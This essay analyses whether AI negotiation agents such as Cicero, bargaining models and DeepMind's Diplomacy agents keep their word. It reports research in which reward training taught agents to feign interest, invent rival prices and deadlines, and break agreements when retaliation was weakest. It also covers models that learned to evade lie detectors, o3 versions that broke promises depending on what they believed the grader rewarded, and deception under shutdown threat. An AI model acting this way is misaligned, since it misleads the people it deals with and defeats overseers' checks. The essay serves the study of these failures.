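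The condition also fails near the end of a game. If the players know which round is the last, neither has any trust left to protect in that round, so both choose low effort. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Diplomacy fits the formula only roughly, because the payoffs change every turn and a successful attack can eliminate the player who would have taken revenge. The condition is also useless for an agent that doesn't count the future loss, such as Cicero, which had only a weak tendency to act in line with its past dialogue.

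Farrell and Rabin point out that a proposal to cooperate under trigger strategies is self-committing but still not self-signalling. A player who intends to cheat gets 8 once and 6 afterwards, which is more than the 6 per round they would get without the proposal. The proposal becomes self-signalling only if the punishment is sufficiently worse than never having cooperated. With δ at 1/2, the punishment would have to hold the cheat below 4 points per round, which is impossible in the effort game because low effort always earns at least 6. In Diplomacy, however, a betrayed player can attack as well as withdraw from the alliance.

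### What training for payoff alone teaches

Reinforcement learning on an agent's own payoff encourages honest talk only where honesty earns more. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported an early case in which it encouraged deception instead. Two players divided a pool of books, hats and balls, and each had private values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and were then trained to maximize the value of the items they obtained. Some feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession. For example, an agent that values a hat at 5 and a ball at 0 can ask for both and then "compromise" by taking only the hat. It receives a reward of 5, with no penalty for feigning interest in the ball.

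Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured how such training affects honesty. Their agents bargained over goods such as a kilogram of rice. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer had a higher maximum price. In each round, both wrote a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never reached a deal, both got nothing.

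The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. When it played the buyer and made a deal, its reward was

(v_B − p) / (v_B − v_S),

where p is the price paid, v_B the buyer's maximum and v_S the seller's minimum. Suppose these limits are $2.50 and $1.50. A buyer who pays $2.00 gets a reward of 0.5. If it falsely says that another shop sells the rice for $1.60, and this brings the price down to $1.70, the reward rises to 0.8. The formula has no term for whether the message was true.

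In the main tests, the trained agent knew both limits, while its untrained opponent knew only its own limit and the range of possible values for the other. GPT-5.2 rated the trained agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against its own interest. A rating of 2 meant that it withheld information without lying. The researchers used two reinforcement learning algorithms, called GRPO and CISPO, and compared each trained agent with the original model:

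| Trained agent | Algorithm | Change in price, as a share of the gap between the limits | Change in honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

When the buyer's and seller's price limits were a dollar apart, the trained buyers paid about 45 cents less. The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's maximum, so that buyer lost money on average. The seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower.

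Trained buyers relied on messages to influence the price more than trained sellers did. In a separate test without messages, a trained buyer's effect on the price fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A trained seller still got its higher price, but the share of games that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. This shows that the buyer's messages influenced the price, but not that the false ones were responsible. Some of the fall in honesty may also reflect tougher bargaining in general, because the untrained sellers' ratings fell by about 0.1 when they faced trained buyers.

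General models were misleading in this game even without the training. Five of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both limits and their opponent did not. They gained little from it, since the uninformed side usually got the larger share. Training a smaller model on payoff made it both less honest and better at getting a favourable price.

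The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a reputation for lying could not hurt them, which corresponds to δ = 0 in the repeated game. Both experiments also involve misstated preferences or facts rather than broken promises. The bargaining game carried out every trade automatically once the offers met, so there was no promise to break. Still, the experiments show that an agent can learn to use misleading words when its reward depends only on the outcome. The same kind of reward could teach an agent to break a promise that no longer benefits it.

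Scores based on outcomes can also miss misconduct that doesn't improve the outcome. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including Deal or No Deal. When an agent could talk with the user it represented, that user's payout rose by 13.7% on average, but misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. Agents made false statements about earlier offers, invented deadlines and rival buyers, and agreed to terms outside the game, such as guaranteed future work, which nobody in the game could carry out. None of this misconduct was correlated with the payout, so training on payouts might not remove it.

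### Rewarding an agent for keeping its word

The obvious correction is to include honesty in the reward. As Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe, Liao and colleagues did this for a bargaining agent in 2022 by penalising statements that a hand-coded detector flagged as false. A reward for follow-through would compare the agent's promises with its actions instead. A simple version is

reward = u − c × B,

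where u is the agent's score, B is the number of its broken commitments, and c is the penalty for each.

In the Channel example, the promise to stay out makes England less likely to guard the Channel, so entering is then worth 15.6% to France and staying out is worth 14%. A penalty of 2 percentage points is more than the gain of 1.6, so breaking the promise no longer pays. But the agent has other choices. Suppose that "Let's both focus on Germany this year" lowers the chance that England guards the Channel from 60% to 25%:

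| What France does | Expected score | Broken commitment? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to stay out and does | 14.0% | No | 14.0% |
| Promises to stay out and enters | 15.6% | Yes | 13.6% |
| Sends only the vague message and enters | 15.0% | No | 15.0% |
| Says nothing about its plans and enters | 13.6% | No | 13.6% |

With this penalty, the agent's best choice is to reassure England without promising anything definite and then attack. Training with this reward would probably reduce broken promises, but the agent would still attack England about as often, and England would have less reliable information. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the vague message never triggers it.

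Other ways of counting promises create other loopholes. If the agent earns a bonus for every promise it keeps, it can promise things it would have done anyway. If its reward depends on the share of promises it keeps, it can keep nine trivial promises, break the one that matters, and still score 90%. A designer could reduce these problems by giving credit only for promises that were specific, that another player relied on, and that required the agent to give something up. However, the scoring software can assess any of these conditions incorrectly.

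Detection errors weaken the penalty too. The software that Wongkamjan and colleagues used caught 71% of the broken commitments that experts found. At that rate, a penalty of 2 points takes only 1.4 points on average from an agent that breaks a promise, less than the 1.6 points it gains. Raising c to 2.5 would be enough here, but agents would also lose more points to false alarms, which made up about half of that software's flags. An agent penalized this way may learn to avoid making promises or to phrase them so that the software misreads them. Cundy and Gleave found that models trained with lie detectors sometimes learn to evade the detectors.

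If a reward penalised broken promises, with perfect detection and a penalty larger than any possible gain, an agent that maximised it would never break a promise the penalty covered. A trained agent only approximates this behaviour and may act differently in situations that training didn't cover. The reward also doesn't measure sincerity, since an agent that lies about its plan but ends up doing what it said incurs no penalty.

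### Punishment by other players

A penalty can also come from the other players. Kramár and colleagues, at DeepMind, took Diplomacy agents that had learned to play without talking and gave them two negotiation protocols:

- In *Mutual Proposal*, two players can agree to keep the peace for the coming turn. The agreement takes effect if both propose it. An agent proposes peace if its simulations of the turn give it a better chance of winning with the agreement than without it.
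- In *Propose-Choose*, each agent can offer every other player a contract that lists all the orders both of them will give. Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect if both parties choose it.

In Propose-Choose, the agents rank contracts by multiplying the two players' gains over what each could expect without the contract. A contract that adds 6 percentage points to one player's chance of winning and 1 to the other's scores 6, while one that adds 3 to each scores 9. This rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, favours contracts that the other side is likely to accept.

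When every agreement was binding, negotiating agents, called Baseline Negotiators, won up to 56% more often than silent ones under the Mutual Proposal protocol and up to 2.5 times as often under Propose-Choose. But Conditional Deviators, which break an agreement whenever they expect to gain by it, exploited them easily, winning two or three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators they played against.

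The researchers then built two kinds of agent that react to a broken agreement. A *Binary Negotiator* makes no further agreements with the offender for the rest of the game, much as a trigger strategy ends cooperation. A *Sanctioning Agent* attacks. It stops maximising only its own chance of winning, V_i, and instead maximises

V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the offender's chance of winning and α was set to 1. Suppose that one action gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance and the offender 18%, while an attack on the offender gives them 17% and 9%. The attack scores 8 and the other action 2, so the agent attacks, at a cost of 3 points to itself.

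Refusing further agreements greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. This fits the repeated-game argument, because sanctions left a deviator worse off than losing a partner would have. Sanctioning Agents punish only after a breach, so they keep all the benefits of negotiation when every agent honors its agreements.

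A Conditional Deviator gives itself away early by breaking agreements for tiny gains. The researchers therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps every agreement until two conditions hold: the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough, and the other players' ability to make it suffer is small enough. They chose the two thresholds by testing many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each:

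| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator keeps 99.8% of its agreements, but it breaks the rest when its partner can do least about it. It won over half of the games in which it broke one, while an average player wins one in seven. Part of that difference arose because the agent waited for a favourable position before betraying its partner. Still, the 99.8% rate is a poor guide to what the agent will do when a betrayal could decide the game. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also often keep their promises until one crucial breach late in the game.

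Sanctions therefore make frequent betrayal unprofitable, but they don't guarantee that an agent will keep a particular promise. They also depend on players who are willing to put themselves at a disadvantage to punish others, and that disadvantage grows with the number of offenders. A Sanctioning Agent might do better by leaving the punishment to others or by breaking an agreement itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, so further learning could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might help.

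The fixed protocols also made breaches easy to identify and left no room for vague promises. Punishing a breach for the rest of the game would be risky when agents negotiate in ordinary language. The software from the games with Cicero wrongly flagged about 0.4% of truthful messages. People in those games sent an average of 107 messages each. If the software's errors were independent, an honest player who sent that many would have about a one in three chance of being falsely accused at least once. Sanctioning Agents don't forgive, so a single false accusation or honest change of plan could turn an ally into an enemy.

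### Commitments that bind

A designer can more directly guarantee that an agent keeps its promises by removing the option to break them. Before an agent like Cicero chose its final orders, a program could delete every action that contradicted the agent's messages. The Baseline Negotiators work this way. This method guarantees that the agent keeps each promise the program interprets correctly, but it does little when promises are vague, because vague promises permit almost any action. It also prevents the agent from breaking a promise to respond to an emergency. Players who are not bound can also exploit the agent. If only Susan binds herself to high effort, Roberto earns 8 with low effort and she earns 5, less than the 6 she would have earned without the commitment.

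Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, avoid this by binding either everybody or nobody. In what they call a *Markov Commitment Game*, each step has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. All the agents see the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the whole set.
3. If they all commit, the game carries out the proposed actions. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

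In the effort game, Susan and Roberto can each propose high effort, commit only if the other has proposed it too, and choose low effort if there is no deal. If both follow this strategy, each gets 7. If Susan instead proposes low effort, which Roberto refuses, or refuses to commit herself, she gets at most 6. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents always refuse to commit and choose low effort.

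Zhu and colleagues developed a learning method to help agents find the better outcome. If m is the set of proposals, a the actions the agents would choose without a deal, q the probability that all of them commit, and Q_i agent i's expected total reward, the agent's value for given m and a is

V_i = q × Q_i(m) + (1 − q) × Q_i(a).

Each agent learns three policies. Its action policy learns only from steps without a deal, because the agent's free choice has no effect in steps with one. Its commitment policy learns to accept proposals that are better for it than having no deal. Its proposal policy also accounts for how a proposal affects the other agents' willingness to commit. Proposing low effort would earn Susan 8 if Roberto committed to high effort, but he learns to refuse, so q falls to zero and she gets 6. Proposing high effort raises q and brings her closer to 7. An optional extra term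 penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no deal.

In tests on the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a deal, they almost always defected, so the training hadn't made them generally cooperative. Agents trained separately by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the commitment stage, ended in mutual defection. The method also worked when each agent had to estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, although learning was less steady. When a partner always proposed defection, the trained agents refused the deal and defected too.

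In another test, a player could give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. No deal for a single step could benefit both, but if they took turns, each would gain a net 1 point every two steps. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to alternate. Cicero had no way to secure this kind of promise to return a favour later.

Binding commitments can still lead agents to promise less. Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which each player can put one unit into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. These runs used the extra term in the learning rule. Every contribution adds 0.5 to the group's total payoff, so the reported totals imply how many players contributed:

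| Players | Rate of agreement | Total payoff | Total if everyone contributed | Implied contributors | Fewest contributors needed for contributing to beat no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7 |

The last two columns nearly match. Zhu and colleagues report that most agents proposed to contribute, and the totals suggest that the others promised nothing whenever the deal could go ahead without them. When four of the five players contribute, each player receives 1.2 units from the pool. Each contributor nets 0.2, which is better than the zero they would get without a deal, so they accept even though the fifth player gets 1.2 without contributing. All five do what they proposed, so all five are perfectly consistent, including the one who contributes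 nothing.

The guarantee also requires something outside the agents that can enforce the deal. In these experiments, the game carried out the committed actions. Diplomacy has no such mechanism, and adding one would change the game. Even when a platform can enforce deals, the agents have to state their proposals in a form it can execute. Zhu and colleagues' proposals are lists of actions, which are unambiguous but can't express most of what people promise each other in words.

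## Whether matching words to actions makes an agent honest

Meta called Cicero's dialogue "largely honest" mainly because its messages described its plans. The reasoning behind that claim needs five premises:

1. The action that an agent's planner has chosen is the agent's intention.
2. The agent's messages express that intention.
3. An agent whose messages express its intentions does not deceive anyone about them.
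4. Not deceiving others about one's intentions is honesty, or at least the part of honesty that matters between players.
5. The agent keeps this property in other settings and under stronger optimisation.

The first four premises would make Cicero honest at Diplomacy. Calling it an honest agent in general also requires the fifth.

### Whether a plan is an intention

Cicero's planner computes a list of orders, and it isn't obvious that this counts as intending anything. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a common definition of intention, "choice with commitment", which Cohen and Levesque proposed in 1990. On this account, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, an agent looks for ways to achieve what it intends, uses that intention to screen out other intentions, and tracks whether its attempts succeed.

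Cicero does only some of this, and it makes choices with very little commitment. If it plans to attack Burgundy, it looks for help by working out which orders to request from England. But because Cicero keeps replanning, the plan doesn't rule out later plans that conflict with it, and on the next turn Cicero doesn't check whether the attack achieved its purpose.

Park and colleagues offer a reply in an appendix on whether AI systems have beliefs and goals. Under functionalism, a widely held view in philosophy and cognitive science, a state is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Cicero's planned action plays part of the role of an intention, if only for a minute, because it influences what Cicero writes and Cicero will carry it out if nothing changes. A short-lived intention is enough for sincerity, which concerns only the moment of speaking.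 Park and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers require more, such as internal representations that everyday psychology describes largely correctly.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention in artificial agents by their persistent goals rather than by beliefs or states of mind. By that definition, Cicero's most stable intention is to get a high score, an intention its messages don't express.

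The premise is harder to defend for language models, since they often have no separate plan. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take words like "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors when applied to their bargaining agents.

There is some evidence that models can have a state that resembles an intention. *The Point of No Return* estimated, after each sentence of a model's reasoning, how likely the model was to end up deceiving. In 16.0% to 58.2% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model, a single sentence raised that probability by more than 30 percentage points. The model seems to settle on deception at that sentence. The remaining cases had no such sentence.

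The first premise is acceptable for Cicero if "intention" means only its current plan. But people trust stated intentions partly because they expect them to last, and Cicero's plans give much less reason for that trust.

### Whether the message expresses the plan

Cicero's dialogue model writes messages about a plan it didn't choose. Bakhtin and colleagues approximated the purpose of each human message as the actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take after it if nobody wrote anything more. This is looser than stating a plan, because the intent can include actions that the message never mentions. For example, a French player who warns Germany about Russia may want a German army to go east, and the intent can include that German order even if the message only discusses Russia.

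Still, a message can express a plan even if the planner didn't choose the words. If a government tells its ambassador what it will do and leaves the wording to them, the ambassador's statement expresses the government's intention, because a different intention would have led to a different statement. Cicero mostly passes this test, since changing the planned action changes what the dialogue model tends to write. By the earlier estimates, 1% to 3% of the messages it sent contradicted the plan, so the second premise is roughly true of its orders for the current turn. The premise is often false of language-model agents, whose announcements in some games regularly differed from the plans they had just written.

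### True statements chosen for their effect

The third premise treats lying and deceiving as the same thing. The economist Sobel defines them separately in *Lying and Deception in Games*. Lying depends on a message's accepted meaning, so it can be identified without knowing how the audience responds, whereas deception depends on how the audience interprets the message. A lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive, and a true statement can deceive if the speaker expects the listener to draw the wrong conclusion.

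Checking Cicero's messages against its plan catches some lies, but a true message can still mislead. In the earlier example, Cicero plays England and plans to move against Russia in the Barents Sea, but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. A Russian player who concludes that England wants nothing more is wrong, even though Cicero hasn't lied.

People also seem to judge deception by its effect on the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* compares several automatic measures with human ratings of deception. A measure based on the listener's false beliefs matched the ratings most closely, ahead of a count of false statements.

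Matching messages to plans prevents an agent from lying about its plans, but the agent can still deceive other players about them. A defender of the premise can answer, as in the earlier defence of silence, that players know the others choose what to reveal. But then the Russian player's own caution prevents the false belief, and Cicero would have sent the same message to a more trusting player.

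### Honesty about orders alone

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines honesty as saying what one believes to be true, and truthfulness as saying what is true. Neither definition is limited to one subject, so an agent that describes its planned actions accurately but lies about other things is not honest. Cicero's intents covered only orders, and it made false excuses about other things, such as claiming to have missed a message.

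The second half of the fourth premise is easier to defend. Players lose territory because of orders, not because an opponent falsely claims to have a girlfriend. An ally who gets accurate information about this turn's orders can coordinate with Cicero even if its small talk is false.

However, players also use each other's accounts of past turns to predict future moves. Allies who believed Cicero's excuse often kept working with it. If they had known it preferred its own plan, they might have guarded their borders. A lie about the last turn can therefore do as much damage as a lie about the current one, so honesty about orders is only part of what matters between players.

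### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents play a thousand games of Diplomacy, sending the same messages and giving the same orders, and neither misstates its plan. The first drafts lies whenever they would help, but a filter blocks every one. The second has no filter and could send the same lies, but chooses to tell the truth.

The two agents are equally good for an ally in one of those games. Both are honest if honesty is a pattern of behaviour, but if it is a trait of character, only the second can be, because the first is kept from lying by an outside check.

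It also matters why the second agent tells the truth. It may do so because honesty wins games, or because it values honesty for its own sake. The differences appear only when something changes:

| Change | Agent with a filter | Agent that is truthful because it wins | Agent that values truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about plans starts to pay | Stays truthful | Starts lying | Stays truthful |
| Somebody removes the filter | Starts lying | No change | No change |
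| A subject comes up that the filter doesn't check | Lies if it helps | Lies if it helps | Stays truthful |

A filter that keeps an agent's messages consistent with its plans can be more dependable than a free choice, if the agent would choose honesty only because it is to its advantage. Cicero mostly relied on a filter. Zijlstra says in *AI Finds A Way* that matching messages to plans had "a good strategic reason", because each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next message. But Cicero did not weigh that reason during a game. If lying had become more useful, its messages would still have followed its plans until somebody changed the program.

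Bachrach and Kramár (2022) write in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that sanctioning DeepMind's negotiating agents for broken promises helps "keep them honest". Yet one agent, the Learned Deviator, faced those sanctions and kept over 99% of its agreements, but broke the others when it gained most by doing so.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this thought experiment. During training, an automated process called a *grader* scores a model's answers. A model that seeks a high score and a model that seeks to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

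They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run:

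| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The other condition shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward, and that this dependence was stronger later in training. The 9% alone would make the late version look like the more honest one. These versions came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have made both copies think more about promises in general, which would affect the individual rates more than the difference between them.

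*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) similarly reports that whether a model stayed honest during reinforcement learning depended on the ratio between two payoffs. The predicted tipping point was 1/p, where p is the model's success rate at the task before training. This gives about 1.3 for a model that succeeds 77% of the time and about 1.5 for one that succeeds 66% of the time. One would expect this tipping point if training favours whichever of honest work and bluffing earns more reward on average. Some models just below the tipping point became dishonest and then recovered as they got better at the task, so greater ability can also make honesty the more rewarding choice.

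### Stronger optimisation

Better search for persuasive messages could make Cicero much less honest without any change to its dialogue model or its check against the plan. Suppose that 0.9% of the drafts that pass this check still contradict the plan, as in the calibration games, and that a false promise always has the highest value to Cicero. A program that sends the best of n such drafts will send a false promise whenever there is at least one among them. If the errors are independent, the probability is

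1 − 0.991ⁿ,

which is 7% for 8 drafts and 60% for 100. Cicero's rule of choosing at random among the best five of eight would keep it to about 1.4%. A filter that is good enough for a program that picks its messages fairly loosely may be useless for one that searches hard for the most effective thing to say.

Training can have a similar effect. In the simulations for *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers optimised language models to win over audiences:

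| Task | Gain | Change in misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Attracting engagement on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that learned through training to negotiate better and to cite made-up market prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the agents became less honest after training on cheap goods such as rice, and that this drop also appeared when they bargained over expensive goods. The researchers tested those agents only on bargaining.

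General models don't reliably match their words to their actions. Every model that Casey and colleagues tested in their game about a deadly room deceived others at least some of the time, with rates from 6% to 100% and an average of 73%. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announced their next move, and 44% of the announcements turned out false even though the agents had no permission to lie. With permission, 65% did. These figures count any failure to follow through, including honest changes of plan.

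### Whether honesty or deception carries over from games

Cicero's honesty is limited to Diplomacy. Its intents are lists of orders for armies and fleets, so in a rent negotiation its messages would have no plan to match. Deception built for one game is just as limited. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* rates one such mechanism, for games with hidden roles, as having "near-zero ecological validity" because it needs a fixed group of players with identifiable roles and a set list of actions. A designer could reuse Cicero's method elsewhere, but would have to build a new planner and gather new data.

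A general language model uses the same network for games and for everything else, so what it learns in one could affect the other. Experiments outside games suggest that dishonesty can spread. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that mixing 1% harmful examples into ordinary training data was enough to make models behave dishonestly. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reviews this research and describes one proposed explanation, that a model maintains something like a "character" and that bad behaviour in a narrow area changes the whole character.

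This explanation doesn't clearly predict what happens after training on a game. Honest people bluff at poker, so a model might learn that bluffing belongs in games and keep the same character elsewhere. It might instead learn that deception is a good way to achieve its goals.

In *Among Us*, a post about the game of that name, researchers trained linear probes on simple factual questions, with the model told to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. The probes also worked well when the model played the game, in which impostors lie to survive. Dishonesty in the two settings therefore seems to have something in common inside the model, but this doesn't show that training a model to lie in the game would make it lie elsewhere. The model has probably also read many descriptions of the game in which impostors lie.

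The evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations is limited too. *MoralReason* (2025) discusses an experiment by Tennant and colleagues, who trained a language model with moral rewards in simple games. The model applied what it had learned to similar games, but *MoralReason* points out that the games were too alike to prove much about generalisation.

A competitive setting is not always enough to produce deception. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models played 20 Questions, and deception meant denying the answer they had settled on. Telling the models that they could win or lose hardly increased deception. A threat of shutdown raised it by 42.00% for Qwen-3-235B and 26.72% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while GPT-4o never deceived.

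None of these experiments trained a model to lie or to keep its word in a negotiation game and then tested it on ordinary work, so the form of the fifth premise that matters most here remains largely untested for general models. The results on stronger optimisation give reason to doubt the premise.

### Whether deceiving people in a game is wrong

The argument so far assumes that it would be good for an agent to be honest in Diplomacy. But promises aren't binding under the rules, and all players accept this. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which presents a language model trained to play Werewolf, defends the model's deception on these grounds and compares it to bluffing in poker. The comparison is reasonable within the game, but it doesn't show whether the model will deceive people outside it, which is again the question of transfer.

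Some players have objected to too much loyalty. *Meta-Gaming and Diplomacy* describes the Karma League of the early 1970s, whose members guaranteed never to break an agreement with one another in any game. They kept the membership secret, and other players condemned the league. Although the members were completely reliable towards each other, they were unfair to everyone else they played with.

A column by the games shop Face to Face Games takes the opposite view, arguing that nobody should lie outright, even in a game, but that concealment is harmless because games with hidden information depend on it. By this standard, Cicero's silence before an attack was acceptable, but its false apology afterwards was not.

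Diplomacy players arguably do lie to each other, but they have agreed to allow it. Philosophers who think that a lie requires an invitation to trust the speaker might disagree, since the rules warn everyone not to trust anyone. But a false promise works only if the other player trusts it, and the speaker is usually trying to win that trust. The players' agreement excuses false promises about orders, but it is less clear that it excuses a false story about a phone call, because players may reasonably take such remarks as ordinary conversation between people.

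### Opponents who did not know they faced a program

Players who agree to let opponents bluff have not necessarily agreed to play against a machine. The website that hosted Cicero's games in 2022 told users that it took part in AI research and that some game types included AI players, but nobody told Cicero's 82 opponents about the agent before they played.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell players that Cicero was a program. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. The second concern had some basis, since several players in their earlier experiments without dialogue said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. After the Cicero games, the researchers informed all the participants, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and offered them ways to get in touch.

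Waiting until afterwards to tell players that Cicero was an AI can be defended on the grounds that the stakes were low and that experimenters often withhold information that would change how people behave. But people who learn the truth afterwards can no longer refuse to take part, even if they can still refuse publication. They had also spent hours negotiating with what they took to be a person, a false belief that Cicero strengthened by inventing a girlfriend.

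In the 2024 games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players knew they would face Cicero, and it still won 20 of the 24 games. Its share of the seats would give it about 14 wins by chance. The results aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because each game included several copies of Cicero, so players could not single out one program as they could have done before. But the 2024 results suggest that the earlier researchers could have run a less deceptive test, telling people about Cicero in advance, and still learned how well it played. They could not have learned whether it would pass as human among people who had no reason to suspect a program.
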